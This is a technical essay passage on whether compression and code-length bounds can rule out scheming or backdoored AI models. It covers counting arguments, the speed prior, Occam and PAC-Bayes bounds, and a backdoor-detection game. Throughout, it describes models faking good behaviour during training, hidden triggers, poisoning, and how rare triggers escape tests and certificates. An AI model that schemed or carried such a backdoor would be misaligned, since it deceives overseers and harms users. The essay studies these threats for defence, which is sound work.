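Hubinger compares models that all behave perfectly in training. They need about the same world knowledge and planning ability, so their lengths differ mainly because of their goals. A model that has the intended goal must store all of it, which takes many bits if the goal is complicated. A model whose goal is to do what its designers intend needs only a reliable way of identifying those intentions. A scheming model can have almost any long-term goal, including one with a very short description, such as collecting gold coins. While running, it infers that cooperating in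 training will help it collect coins later. The details of the intended goal then appear only in its temporary calculations, so its weights do not have to store them as a separate goal.

Deletion cannot remove a hidden policy when the same planning produces the good behavior in training and the bad behavior later, because the program contains no separate trigger to delete.

Carlsmith accepts that schemers can probably have simpler goals, but doubts that this saves much. A schemer has to understand honesty, helpfulness and its own training to fake good behavior, so its world knowledge already contains those concepts. Making one of them the goal requires only a pointer to it, and by the 50-bit estimate a schemer saves at most about 50 bits. If one weight stores one bit, 50 bits is one twenty-billionth of a model with a trillion weights. The extra reasoning about when to cooperate may also need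 its own weights, which would offset some of the saving.

Carlsmith also finds the argument's predictions odd. If training selected very strongly for short goals, a model trained to collect gold coins might end up with the goal of maximizing hydrogen, only because that goal was the easiest to specify. Most accounts of scheming expect the final goal to have some connection with what the model was trained on.

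### Code length ignores running time

A scheming program that works out at run time what its designers want can be short, but it is slow. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* (2022) compares it with two other programs. One is an honest program that stores a good approximation of the intended goal and pursues it directly. The other explicitly checks whether it has left training, for example by looking for the factors of a huge number published as a factoring challenge, and then chooses between the intended goal and its own.

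The program with the check is longer than the honest one, because it contains the check and a second goal, and it is slower because it has to run the check. It therefore loses whether selection favors short programs or fast ones. The slow schemer saves $\Delta L$ bits compared with the honest program but takes $\Delta t$ extra steps. If each step counts as much as $\lambda$ bits, the honest program wins when

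$$\lambda \, \Delta t > \Delta L.$$

A schemer that is 50 bits shorter than the alternative but takes a million more steps scores worse overall if each step counts for more than 0.00005 bits. The post argues that storing a fact usually takes fewer resources than rediscovering it in every episode, but it presents this as an intuition and includes a request for evidence.

Code length corresponds to $\lambda = 0$, so it does not penalize the slow schemer. Parameter count penalizes it indirectly, because a longer chain of reasoning needs more layers, and each layer of an ordinary network has its own weights. But if the network applies one block of weights repeatedly, extra steps add almost nothing to its description. Rewriting a network as a loop can therefore shorten the description while leaving plenty of time to scheme.

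A limit on running time would restore the penalty. The post proposes training with a few repetitions and adding more only when performance requires them. However, Hubinger has objected that the fastest model that just fits its training data is often about the size at which networks generalize worst. *Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* adds the objection, based on Hubinger's construction, that pressure for speed may select a model that learns other models as it runs.

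### What counting arguments can establish

Arguments for scheming often count possibilities instead of comparing description lengths. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) gives their general form: if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, we should expect an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y. For scheming, the argument is that many goals would lead a model to fake good behavior but few would make it honest, so training will probably produce a schemer.

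Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, applied the same reasoning to a case with a known answer. A network learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of functions that fit all the examples is about 19,999 to the power of 100 million. Almost none of them gets even half the other problems right. Counting functions therefore predicts that the network will fail on new problems, but such networks do generalize.

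Some networks fit the training data but fail on other data. Belrose and Pope describe experiments by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately rewarded networks for failing on a separate set of examples. The resulting networks were almost perfect on the training data and no better than chance on new data, and their weights were usually close to those of normal networks. Ordinary training consistently avoids these bad networks even though they are close by, so the number of them is a poor guide to what training will find.

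Steven Byrnes replied that counting works if one counts programs instead of functions. If a model has $N$ bits available and a program needs $\ell$ of them, the other $N - \ell$ bits can take any values, so the model can contain that program in $2^{N-\ell}$ ways. Shorter programs have more variants, which agrees with the observation that networks find the short rule for addition. The same reasoning favors a schemer with a short goal.

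On this way of counting, Carlsmith's small saving of 50 bits gives a program $2^{50}$ times as many variants, or about a million billion. Whether that matters depends on how training responds to length. If each bit saved doubles a program's chances, which Carlsmith does not assume, 50 bits could decide the outcome. If training responds only to savings that free enough weights to improve performance, 50 bits out of a trillion make no difference.

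Belrose and Pope also object to the simplicity argument. If "simple" means "short in a language that gives likely programs short codes", then calling schemers simple only repeats that they are likely. If it refers to the actual tendencies of network training, they think the evidence suggests that schemers are not simple. Networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change, whereas a schemer must change its behavior sharply in response to a subtle cue. Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming arises spontaneously at 0.1 percent or less. Planted backdoors, such as those Souly and colleagues created with poisoned documents, show that networks can learn sharp changes when training examples reward them. A schemer that waits until after training gets no such examples, so those experiments do not refute the estimate, but the evidence from addition does not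 justify a number so low either.

A comment on the essay mentions a case where unintended behavior arose without scheming. Langosco and colleagues trained a system on a video game in which the coin it had to reach always lay at the far right, and the system learned to go right wherever the coin was. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training episodes fixed the problem. The system's behavior outside training depended on whether the training data penalized the simpler rule.

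### When a conditional rule pays for itself

A theory of compression can turn that dependence into a prediction. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, propose that a network trained on $N$ examples behaves as if it chose the model $p$ with the smallest value of

$$L(p) + N \cdot D(p).$$

Here $L(p)$ is the length of the model, and $D(p)$ is the average number of extra bits needed to encode each correct answer with $p$ instead of the true probabilities. A longer model is worth choosing when its savings on the data exceed its extra length, which happens above

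$$N^* = \frac{L(p_2) - L(p_1)}{D(p_1) - D(p_2)}.$$

For example, a model that is 10,000 bits longer but saves 0.1 bits per example becomes the better choice at 100,000 examples.

One experiment tested this on images of handwritten digits, which a network had to classify as smaller or greater than 5. The images came from several simulated environments. A digit's shape indicated the right answer in all of them, but the link between color and answer varied between environments. Each image also had a small watermark from a set of random patterns specific to its environment. A network that memorizes these patterns can identify an image's environment and adjust its answer.

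Marty and colleagues estimated the length of each rule by shuffling all the other features and training networks on the result. The estimate is the total number of extra bits needed to encode the answers while the networks were still learning, so a rule counts as simple if a network learns it from few examples. They then trained networks on the original images and shuffled one feature at a time in the test images to see which mattered most.

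With little data, the networks relied on color, and with more data they switched to shape. In a second experiment, where the watermarks were highly predictive, they relied on shape at intermediate dataset sizes and switched to the watermarks with more data. The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. Under the theory, the switch should be sudden, but the networks changed gradually and mixed the features near the switching point.

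The short color rule fails when colors change, so a short description can be unreliable even if it contains no exceptions. The watermark rule is a latent conditional policy: if a certain pattern appears, treat the image as coming from the matching environment. This rule is part of the best compression because it lets the training data be encoded in fewer bits. Extra data helped the networks drop the color shortcut but also led them to adopt the watermark rule, so in that experiment limiting the data would have prevented them from adopting it.

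The length estimates came from learning curves for each feature alone, so the high correlation shows that these curves predict which feature a network will use when several are available. It does not show that networks find the shortest program in a general language. Marty and colleagues also assume that competing models use entirely separate features, which is unrealistic for most tasks.

By the same formula, even a rule with a rare trigger belongs in the shortest description if $kd > h$, where $h$ is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, $k$ is the number of training examples it applies to, and $d$ is the number of bits it saves on each one. If the 1,135-bit backdoor estimated earlier saves 10 bits per example, 114 examples are enough. This threshold does not depend on the amount of other data, which fits Souly and colleagues' finding that the number of poisoned documents needed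 stays nearly constant as models and datasets grow, although experiments on small images cannot show that compression is the reason. A pretrained model may need even fewer examples, because $h$ is smaller for it.

### What a defender can infer from shortness alone

If Christiano's original intuition is right, a defender needs a model that uses close to the least possible computation. A short program can still use a lot of computation, because its loops may run for a long time. If Hubinger's construction also applies to real tasks, even the smallest circuit may be unsafe, and the defender has to find out whether the model searches for policies as it runs and what that search produces.

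The dispute about goals means we can infer even less from length. On Hubinger's view, the shortest program may be a schemer, so getting closer to the minimum length is not reassuring. If Carlsmith is right that an honest model and a schemer differ by only about 50 bits, no realistic measurement of a model with billions of bits can tell them apart. Belrose and Pope would not expect scheming, but they base this on how networks learn and would be about as confident about a model that compressed poorly.

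Compression gives stronger evidence against separate rules that the training data never rewarded. If a description is known to be within $r$ bits of the minimum, it cannot contain such a rule that adds more than $r$ bits. To use this argument, a defender needs a value for $r$ and must know that the training data contained no examples that made the rule worth its length. For a model with billions of bits, Chaitin's theorem rules out proving a useful value for $r$.

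## Measured code lengths and the guarantees they give on average

Chaitin's theorem limits what anyone can prove about a model's shortest description, but researchers can still build short codes and measure them. The measured length is also useful without an estimate of $B$, because a model with a short code that makes few errors on many examples will probably make few errors on new examples from the same source. This guarantee concerns the average error, which a rare hidden behavior barely changes.

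### Quantizing the weights

Quantization rounds each weight to one of a few allowed values. With 16 allowed values, a weight takes 4 bits instead of the usual 16 or 32. The code stores each weight as a small integer and includes a scale for converting the integers back to weights. If the scale is 0.05, a weight of 0.137 becomes the integer 3, and the receiver reads it as 0.15. A general-purpose compression program can then shorten the list of integers without losing any information.

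The code restores the rounded network exactly, but it is a lossy code for the original. According to Qiu and colleagues, the best methods reach 4 bits per weight or fewer with a minor loss of performance. Rounding cannot go below 1 bit per weight, so the code grows in proportion to the network's size, however little the network has learned. A billion-weight network trained on a handful of examples can be described very briefly by the random seed for its starting weights, the training program and the examples, but quantization would still need at least a billion bits.

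### Coding the training data as the model learns it

Prequential coding avoids sending weights. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, explain it with a sender, Alice, and a receiver, Bob, who start with the same untrained network, the same training program and the same unlabeled images. Only Alice has the labels. She sends the labels for a first batch, using the network's predictions to give likely labels short codewords. Bob decodes them, and both train their networks on the batch, so the networks stay identical. They repeat this until Bob has all the labels and, as a by-product, the trained network.

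A label to which the network gives probability $p$ costs $\log_2(1/p)$ bits. With ten classes, an untrained network that considers them all equally likely pays 3.3 bits per label, while a trained network that gives the right label a probability of 99 percent pays about 0.014. The total is the area under the curve of the network's loss during training:

$$L_{\text{preq}} = \sum_t \log_2 \frac{1}{p_t(x_t)},$$

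where $x_t$ is the batch sent at step $t$ and $p_t$ is the network's prediction at that point. For a language model, the batches contain text instead of labels.

The prequential code restores the exact trained network, as long as the sender's and receiver's computers do the training arithmetic identically. Ollivier and Blier found that it compressed image labels well even for networks with very many weights, whereas codes that send the weights did not compress the labels at all. But the message also has to encode whatever is unpredictable in the data. A network trained on a million coin flips learns almost nothing, yet the message still takes about a million bits. Qiu and colleagues found that for language models with 100 million weights trained on 2 billion tokens, the code was longer than a plain list of the weights at 32 bits each.

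A common remedy is to subtract the number of bits the finished network would need to encode the same data. Marty and colleagues estimated the lengths of their color, shape and watermark rules this way. The difference is the area between the loss curve and its final level, which Yang and colleagues call the regret. Nobody can rebuild the network from that many bits, so the regret is not the length of a working code. Yang and colleagues prove a weaker result, that for networks that fit their training data almost perfectly, the expected regret is an upper bound on the length of the weights in a code tailored to the networks the training procedure tends to produce. A real receiver does not have that code. On two standard collections of small photographs, the regret correlated at more than 0.9 with the gap between performance on training data and on new data.

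### Requential coding

Requential coding, which Qiu and colleagues introduced in July 2026, also has the receiver repeat a training run. The student trains on text that it generates itself, and the message records only which of its own texts to use. Each training step works as follows:

1. The student generates a numbered series of candidate batches, using random numbers from a seed that sender and receiver share.
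2. The sender uses a teacher, usually a copy of the network trained on real data, to pick one candidate. The selection rule makes the picked batch statistically equivalent to a batch that the teacher wrote.
3. The sender transmits the candidate's number.
4. The receiver regenerates that candidate from the shared seed, and both sides train their copies of the student on it.

The receiver never needs the teacher. If teacher and student make the same predictions, the first candidate will do and the message is only a few bits long. If the teacher considers a batch a thousand times as likely as the student does, specifying it takes about 10 bits. On average the cost is close to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure in bits of how far the student's distribution $P_t$ is from the teacher's distribution $Q_t$. Including overhead, the expected length is at most

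$$\sum_t \left[\mathrm{KL}(Q_t \| P_t) + 2\log_2\!\big(1 + \mathrm{KL}(Q_t \| P_t)\big) + 5.21\right].$$

Batches in these experiments contained more than 100,000 tokens, so the overhead was negligible.

For the 100-million-weight models, requential coding used between a tenth and a hundredth as many bits per token as prequential coding, and its total length was less than 4 bits per weight. Qiu and colleagues also tested "compute-optimal" training, which uses about 20 tokens of text per weight, and found that the code used about 1 bit per weight. For all but the smallest models, this figure fell as a power law with model size, so the total length grew more slowly than the number of weights. Among models with the same loss, larger ones needed fewer bits in total because they learn more from each token.

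| Code | What it restores exactly | Bits per weight | Effect of a larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization | The rounded network | About 4 with little loss, never below 1 | Same bits per weight |
| Prequential coding | The trained network | Over 32 in the 100-million-weight language models | Depends mainly on the training data |
| Requential coding | The student | About 1 with compute-optimal training | Fewer bits per weight |

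The requential figures are lengths of codes that nobody has written out. Finding the right candidate can require about $2^{\mathrm{KL}}$ attempts per step, so Qiu and colleagues sampled batches directly from the teacher and added up the KL divergences. They prove that the real code would have nearly the same length, within about 1 percent in one of their runs. The measurement takes 2.33 times the computation of ordinary training and requires a new training run, so it can't produce a code for the exact model in a downloaded file of weights. The code also includes bits for anything the student learned and later forgot.

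At 1 bit per weight, a student with a billion weights takes a billion bits. That is a quarter of the length at the 4 bits per weight used earlier, but still about 880,000 times the 1,135 bits estimated for a backdoor.

### The local learning coefficient

Networks tolerate rounding because many nearby settings of their weights perform almost equally well. Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics, measures this with the local learning coefficient. Let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of weight settings near the trained one whose loss is at most $\epsilon$ higher. Leaving out a logarithmic factor, for small $\epsilon$

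$$V(\epsilon) \propto \epsilon^{\lambda},$$

and the exponent $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient. Picking out a region of that volume takes roughly $\lambda \log_2(1/\epsilon)$ bits. A high $\lambda$ means that the data constrain the weights tightly, so the weights need more precision.

If the loss of a two-weight network rises as either weight moves away from its trained value, the acceptable settings form an ellipse whose area is proportional to $\epsilon$, so $\lambda = 1$. If the loss depends on only one of the weights, the acceptable settings form a strip whose width is proportional to $\sqrt{\epsilon}$, so $\lambda = 1/2$. For $\epsilon = 1/1024$, the ellipse takes about 10 bits to specify and the strip about 5.

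Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) tested this relationship in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, using Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion weights. Pythia is a family of open language models with copies saved at many points in training. For each saved copy, they searched for the coarsest rounding of the weights that raised the loss by no more than 0.5, and they separately estimated $\lambda$ by randomly sampling nearby weight settings. Over long stretches of training, the precision needed rose linearly with the estimated $\lambda$, with $R^2$ of at least 0.98, though the fits left out some of the saved copies. Compressing the models by factoring their weight matrices gave a looser relationship, which flattened out late in training for the largest model.

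Both quantities rise during training, so they would be correlated even if the link between them were weak. The estimates of $\lambda$ are also implausibly low, in the hundreds for models with up to billions of weights. An estimate of $\lambda = 500$, taken literally, would give 5,000 bits at $\epsilon = 1/1024$, far fewer than any working code for such a model needs. Urdshals and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and add that their theory assumes independent examples and does not yet explain what models gain from post-training.

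The coefficient $\lambda$ is a poor test for backdoors because it depends on average loss. Weights that matter only when a rare trigger appears have almost no effect on that average, so they look nearly unconstrained. A model with a low $\lambda$ can therefore still contain a hidden rule.

### From code length to an error rate

The Occam bound turns a code length into a limit on errors. The measured error is the share of mistakes on $n$ independent examples, and the true error is the probability of a mistake on a new input from the same source. For a single model chosen before anyone saw the examples, the true error exceeds the measured error by more than $t$ with probability at most $e^{-2nt^2}$, by Hoeffding's inequality.

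Training breaks the condition, because it selects a model for doing well on those very examples. The guarantee therefore has to hold for every candidate at once. Suppose we accept a total failure probability of $\delta$, and give each model with an $L$-bit code the share $\delta \cdot 2^{-L}$. If no codeword is the beginning of another, the values of $2^{-L}$ add up to at most 1 over all codewords, so the shares add up to at most $\delta$. Setting $e^{-2nt^2} = \delta \cdot 2^{-L}$ and solving for $t$ shows that, with probability at least $1 - \delta$,

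$$\text{true error} \le \text{measured error} + \sqrt{\frac{L \ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The bound holds for any training method, provided the code was fixed before anyone saw the examples. PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC means "probably approximately correct") generalize this by replacing the code with a prior probability for each model. They can also cover a model picked at random from a distribution.

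A stronger version applies when the measured error is zero. A model with true error $\epsilon$ gets all $n$ examples right with probability $(1-\epsilon)^n$, which is at most $e^{-n\epsilon}$. Giving each model the same share as before leads to

$$\text{true error} \le \frac{L \ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

Eamaz and Soltanalian (2026), in *Behavioral Capacity Certificates for Quantized Language Models*, use a form that also works well for small measured errors. If the measured error is $q$, the true error is at most the largest $r$ for which

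$$q \ln\frac{q}{r} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-r} \le \frac{L \ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

### A trillion examples against one trigger

Suppose a model has a code of $L = 10^8$ bits and someone has tested it on $n = 10^{12}$ independent examples. With $\delta = 0.01$, the term $\ln(1/\delta)$ is only 4.6, against 69 million for $L \ln 2$. The square-root version adds

$$\sqrt{\frac{6.93 \times 10^7}{2 \times 10^{12}}} \approx 0.0059,$$

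or about 0.6 percent, to the measured error. If the model made no errors at all, the zero-error version limits the true error to $6.93 \times 10^{-5}$, or about 1 input in 14,000. If it made one error per 10,000 examples, the form that Eamaz and Soltanalian use limits the true error to about 1 in 3,700.

Now suppose the model has a backdoor with the 85-bit trigger from the earlier budget, and that the trigger turns up by chance in one of $2^{85}$ inputs, or about one in $3.9 \times 10^{25}$. The backdoor could work every time and still contribute almost nothing to the true error. The limit of 1 in 14,000 is $2.7 \times 10^{21}$ times too high to exclude it. Excluding it would take

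$$n \approx 6.93 \times 10^7 \times 2^{85} \approx 2.7 \times 10^{33}$$

examples without an error.

Better compression would not solve this, because nearly all of the difficulty comes from the rarity of the trigger. If $L$ fell to zero, the tester would still need $4.6 \times 2^{85}$, or about $1.8 \times 10^{26}$, examples.

### Bounds for language models

The Occam bound does not apply directly to text, because the words in a document depend on one another. The usual loss for a language model also has no upper limit, since a model might give the correct next token a probability close to zero. Researchers limit the loss by mixing a small uniform probability into every prediction.

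The dependence between words is harder to handle. Earlier work counted each document as one example, which left so few examples that the bounds worked only for versions of GPT-2 compressed until they wrote ungrammatical text. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) counts tokens instead. It compares the loss on each token with the loss expected given the text before it. These differences average out even when the tokens depend on one another, so a similar inequality holds. The paper quantizes models to between 2 and 4 bits per weight and uses a dataset of 1.2 trillion tokens, which gives bounds better than random guessing for models as large as LLaMA2-70B.

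The token-level bound limits the model's average loss on next tokens redrawn after each context in the training data. Lotfi and colleagues state that it does not extend to different contexts. A trigger phrase that never appears in the training text creates a different context, so the bound doesn't apply to what the model does after the trigger.

*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) derives bounds that tighten as models grow. Qiu and colleagues tightened them further with requential codes. At 20 training tokens per weight, a code that uses 4 bits per weight takes 0.2 bits per training token for a model of any size. A requential code takes about 0.05 bits, and less as the model grows. For a 247-million-weight model trained on web text one character at a time, the bound exceeded the training loss by 0.26 nats (a nat is 1.44 bits).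 That gap leaves room for even common misbehavior. For example, a flaw that raised the loss by 5 nats on one character in 20 would add 0.25 nats to the average.

### Counting only the update

The bounds become much tighter when the code describes only what finetuning changed. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models to solve problems with checkable answers. They first trained a large adapter, then distilled it into one with very few trainable parameters. Compressed, the small adapters were on average about 1/14,800 the size of the large ones and kept 84 to 97 percent of their accuracy. Because a language model's answers are partly random, the proof treats the random numbers used in sampling as part of the input. The guaranteed accuracy was within 6 to 11 percent of the finetuned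 models' accuracy.

The shortest update is in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026). A judge here is a model that decides whether another model's output is safe. For a judge with 8 billion weights, the smallest adapter stores a 2-bit number for each of the 32 layers and one 16-bit scale shared by all of them, for a total of 80 bits. It would take 576 bits if every layer had its own scale. Making the code prefix-free increases the total from 80 to 91 bits. With 10,000 examples and $\delta = 0.05$, the square-root version of the bound would then add about 5.7 percentage points to the measured error, but the paper uses a tighter formula.

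An 80-bit update is also too short to encode an arbitrary 85-bit trigger, although it could encode a single rare token. The base model's weights add nothing to the code length in this calculation, as long as they were fixed before anyone drew the examples. A backdoor already in the base model affects the bound only if it causes errors on the examples.

Eamaz and Soltanalian save bits differently, by counting sets of weights that behave identically as one. In a toy case, they tried all 19,683 ways to fill a 3-by-3 matrix with −1, 0 and 1, at two levels of precision for the intermediate results. Specifying one of these 39,366 versions takes 15.3 bits, but specifying the behavior of one of them took only 11.9, because it was among ten that made the same predictions. Eamaz and Soltanalian checked all 125 possible inputs, so the ten could not differ on an untested one. For a language model, the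 method has to rely on a random sample of fresh inputs.

### The sparse-feature certificate

Instead of the weights, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*, describe a model's internal activity. They use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites the activity at one layer as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary. They record which features appear in a set of ordinary texts and disable the rest. If the dictionary has $m$ features and $P$ remain in use, the number of possible selections is $\binom{m}{P}$, so the complexity term contains

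$$\ln \binom{m}{P} \le P \ln\frac{em}{P}$$

where the Occam bound has $L \ln 2$. The full bound also includes the loss caused by the autoencoder's imperfect reconstruction and a penalty for texts that need disabled features.

With 70,000 test sequences of 32 tokens each, the certificate puts an upper limit of 13.60 bits per token on the loss of Gemma-2B, an open model from Google. Random guessing would give 17.97, and the measured loss was 6.43. For GPT-2 Small, the limit was 14.84, random guessing would give 15.62, and the measured loss was 7.37.

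Much of the gap for Gemma-2B comes from a loose approximation. The certificate keeps 16,001 of 16,384 features, and the formula assigns about 16,400 nats to this selection. Encoding the same selection by listing the 383 dropped features takes only about 1,800 nats, which would reduce the complexity term from 6.5 bits to about 2.2.

Even with this correction, the certificate provides little evidence about hidden rules in the weights. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal treat both the language model and the autoencoder as fixed, so they do not count the 2 billion weights. They concede that applying Hoeffding's inequality directly to the fixed model gives a tighter bound. At their sample size, that bound would be only about 0.09 bits above the measured loss. They defend the certificate as an explanation of why models generalize, and suggest that unusual feature activity could warn of unfamiliar inputs.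 Random tokens activated more features outside the usual set, but a trigger made of common words might not.

### Frequent and rare misbehavior

All of these bounds concern inputs from the source that supplied the examples, or, for Lotfi and colleagues, contexts in the training text. An attacker who knows a trigger can use it deliberately, even if it would rarely appear by chance. For the street-sign classifier described earlier, a bound based on ordinary photographs would be correct but would not cover signs with the sticker. Lamb and colleagues explicitly require the source of inputs to stay the same. The certificates for their judges assume that the prompts, the system prompt and the model being judged do not change. If a change to any of these gives the judge a different mix of inputs, the certificate needs to be recomputed.

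Latent conditional policies can cause the same problem without an attacker, if all the examples look like training exercises.

The examples may also be poisoned. If an attacker adds images of stop signs with stickers and labels them as speed limit signs, a backdoored model is scored as correct on them, so the backdoor lowers the measured error. The theorem then no longer strictly applies, because the attacker's examples are not random draws from ordinary traffic photographs.

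The bound limits misbehavior that is common among ordinary inputs and that the scoring counts as an error, such as an assistant ignoring its instructions in one of every thousand ordinary requests. The table gives the number of error-free examples needed to exclude a behavior at several frequencies, with 99 percent confidence.

| Frequency of the behavior | Model with a $10^8$-bit code, tested on its training examples | Model fixed before the test, fresh examples |
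|---|---:|---:|
| 1 in 1,000 | 69 billion | 4,600 |
| 1 in 1 million | 69 trillion | 4.6 million |
| 1 in $2^{85}$ | $2.7 \times 10^{33}$ | $1.8 \times 10^{26}$ |

The last column does not depend on the length of the code. Zhu and colleagues likewise point out that their own bound has no penalty for description length when the test data played no part in choosing the model. Someone with fresh, labeled examples therefore learns more from an ordinary test than from compression. The Occam bound is useful when labeled examples are scarce and the same ones must be used for both training and testing.

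Fresh inputs need no labels when they are used to test whether a compressed copy matches its original, because the test only compares the two models' outputs. If the copy was fixed beforehand and agrees with the original on $n$ fresh inputs, the true rate of disagreement is at most $1 - \eta^{1/n}$ with confidence $1 - \eta$. Eamaz and Soltanalian use this formula when their fresh inputs show no disagreement. A million inputs without a disagreement give a limit of about 3 in a million at 95 percent confidence. The copy is then evidence about what the original does on ordinary inputs, but not on triggered ones.

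Testers can make a rare trigger common by putting it into the test themselves, but only if they already suspect that trigger. If they add stickers to 1 percent of the stop signs in a fresh test, a classifier that fails on every sign with a sticker has an error rate of at least 1 percent on the test, and 460 test signs are enough to expose it with 99 percent confidence.

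## Theorems on detecting and hiding backdoors in small classes of functions

Testers rarely know which trigger to look for. A defender who monitors a model in use has an easier job, because an attacker has to send the trigger to use the backdoor, so the defender only has to decide whether each input is a trigger. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) proved that a defender with unlimited computing time can do this for models with short enough descriptions. They also showed that rare triggers are easier to recognize than common ones.

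### The game and the VC dimension

The theorem concerns functions that take a string of bits and output 0 or 1. The attacker and the defender both know which class of functions is allowed, for example all functions with a code of at most $L$ bits. They then play a game:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a probability distribution over inputs and an original function $f$ from the class.
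2. A random draw from that distribution determines the trigger $x^*$.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from the same class. It must differ from $f$ at $x^*$, and it may differ from $f$ on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs.
4. A coin flip decides whether the defender receives $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger. The defender sees the function's full description, can draw more random inputs, and has to say which case it is.

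A defender who guesses wins half the time. How much better a defender can do depends on the class's Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which measures how flexible the class is. A class "shatters" a set of inputs if, for every way of assigning 0s and 1s to them, some function in the class gives those outputs. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set the class shatters.

For example, the class of functions that output 1 for numbers above some threshold and 0 for the rest has VC dimension 1. A suitable threshold can give the number 3 either output, but no threshold gives 1 for 3 and 0 for 7. The same is true of any other pair, because whenever the smaller number gets 1, the larger one does too.

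For a class with VC dimension $d$, the highest confidence the defender can guarantee is

$$\max\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\; 1 - \Theta(d\varepsilon)\right),$$

where $\Theta$ means "up to a constant factor". The proof gives explicit constants. The defender can win with probability at least $1 - 15d\varepsilon$, and an attacker can hold any defender to $1 - (d-1)\varepsilon/2$, except that neither figure falls below one half.

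Shattering $d$ inputs requires $2^d$ different functions, and $L$ bits can describe at most $2^L$ functions, so $d$ is at most the description length $L$. Rare triggers are therefore detectable when $\varepsilon$ is far below $1/L$.

The VC dimension can also be much smaller than $L$. For example, the earlier classifier outputs the first bit of a 20-bit string except on one string. Specifying that string takes about 20 bits, but the class of all such classifiers has VC dimension 1 because each has only one exception. Any two of these classifiers differ on at most two of the 1,048,576 strings, so by the theorem a defender can keep the chance of a wrong answer below about 1 in 35,000.

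For neural networks, ARC notes that the VC dimension is similar to the number of weights. A code length therefore improves on a count of the weights only if it is below roughly one bit per weight.

### Catching the trigger by a vote

The defender tries to predict what the original function would have done on the given input, using only samples from the function received. The method has four steps:

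1. Draw $m - 1$ random inputs and record the received function's outputs on them.
2. Use only these examples to predict the output on the given input.
3. Repeat both steps many times with new random inputs.
4. Report a trigger if more than half of the predictions differ from the function's actual output.

For the second step, Christiano and colleagues use a known prediction method that errs with probability at most $d/m$ when all the examples come from one function in the class. If the defender received the original function, most of the predictions will probably match its output, and a false alarm has probability at most $2d/m$.

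If the function has a backdoor, a prediction can be wrong because the method makes a mistake or because the random examples include an input on which the attacker changed the output. The chance that the examples include such an input is at most $(m-1)\varepsilon$, so the defender chooses $m$ close to $1/(5\varepsilon)$ to keep it below one in five. Voting then makes it very unlikely that bad samples spoil enough predictions to matter. The remaining errors average $3d/m$ over the two cases, which is less than $15d\varepsilon$.

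ARC calls this approach "distillation plus ensembling", because each round trains a student on the suspect model's outputs and the students then vote.

The attacker's best strategy uses a set of inputs that includes $x^*$ and that the class shatters. The outputs on the other inputs in the set then give no information about the output at $x^*$, so the attacker can flip that output without creating an inconsistency that a student could notice.

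### A model with a 100-million-bit code

The table applies the explicit constants to a model with $L = 10^8$. The last column assumes a VC dimension of $10^8$, the largest value that this code length allows.

| Share of inputs on which the functions differ | Confidence guaranteed by voting | Upper limit for any defender |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 in 100 million | 50% | 50% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 50% | 95% |
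| 1 in 10 billion | 85% | 99.5% |
| 1 in 1 trillion | 99.85% | 99.995% |

For the 85-bit trigger used earlier, which appears in one in $2^{85}$ inputs, the chance of a wrong answer is guaranteed to be below $10^{-16}$. The Occam bound would require about $2.7 \times 10^{33}$ error-free examples to exclude the same backdoor in a model of this size. The two results differ because the defender in the game doesn't have to find the trigger. The trigger's rarity now helps the defender, since the students' examples almost never include an input that activates the backdoor.

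With such a rare trigger, the defender does not need a vote, because a single prediction from 10 billion examples has at most a 1 percent chance of being wrong ($d/m = 10^8/10^{10}$). But half of the inputs in the game are triggers, while almost none are in ordinary use. At that error rate, a service that handles a million requests a day could get up to 10,000 false alarms daily. Reducing this to one a day would take about 100 trillion examples.

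### Conditions of the guarantee

The attacker must not be allowed to choose the trigger. Otherwise, as ARC points out, the attacker could find two functions that agree on almost all inputs and use an input on which they differ as the trigger. Nothing would then distinguish the original function from the backdoored one.

It also matters whether the attacker chooses the original function before or after seeing the trigger $x^*$. Christiano and colleagues consider a class in which each function outputs 1 on a single string and 0 on all others. The class has VC dimension 1, so the defender should win easily if the attacker chooses first. But an attacker who sees $x^*$ first can choose an original that outputs 1 only on $x^*$, and a "backdoored" function that outputs 1 only on some other random string. Whether or not the function is backdoored, the defender then receives a function that outputs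 1 on one random string, and an unrelated input on which it outputs 0. No method can therefore do better than guessing. This backdoor removes an exception instead of adding one, which in practice could mean deleting a rule for a rare emergency.

The trigger also has to come from the same distribution as the defender's random examples. A stop sign with a special sticker would not meet this condition. Students trained on ordinary street signs might still classify that sign correctly and expose the backdoor, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

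The theorem requires both the suspect model and its clean version to belong to the class. A lossless code of $L$ bits places the suspect model in the class, and the clean version will usually belong to it too if the backdoor is an extra rule that lengthens the model's description. If the code describes only a lossy copy, the theorem applies to the copy, and the original may be outside the class.

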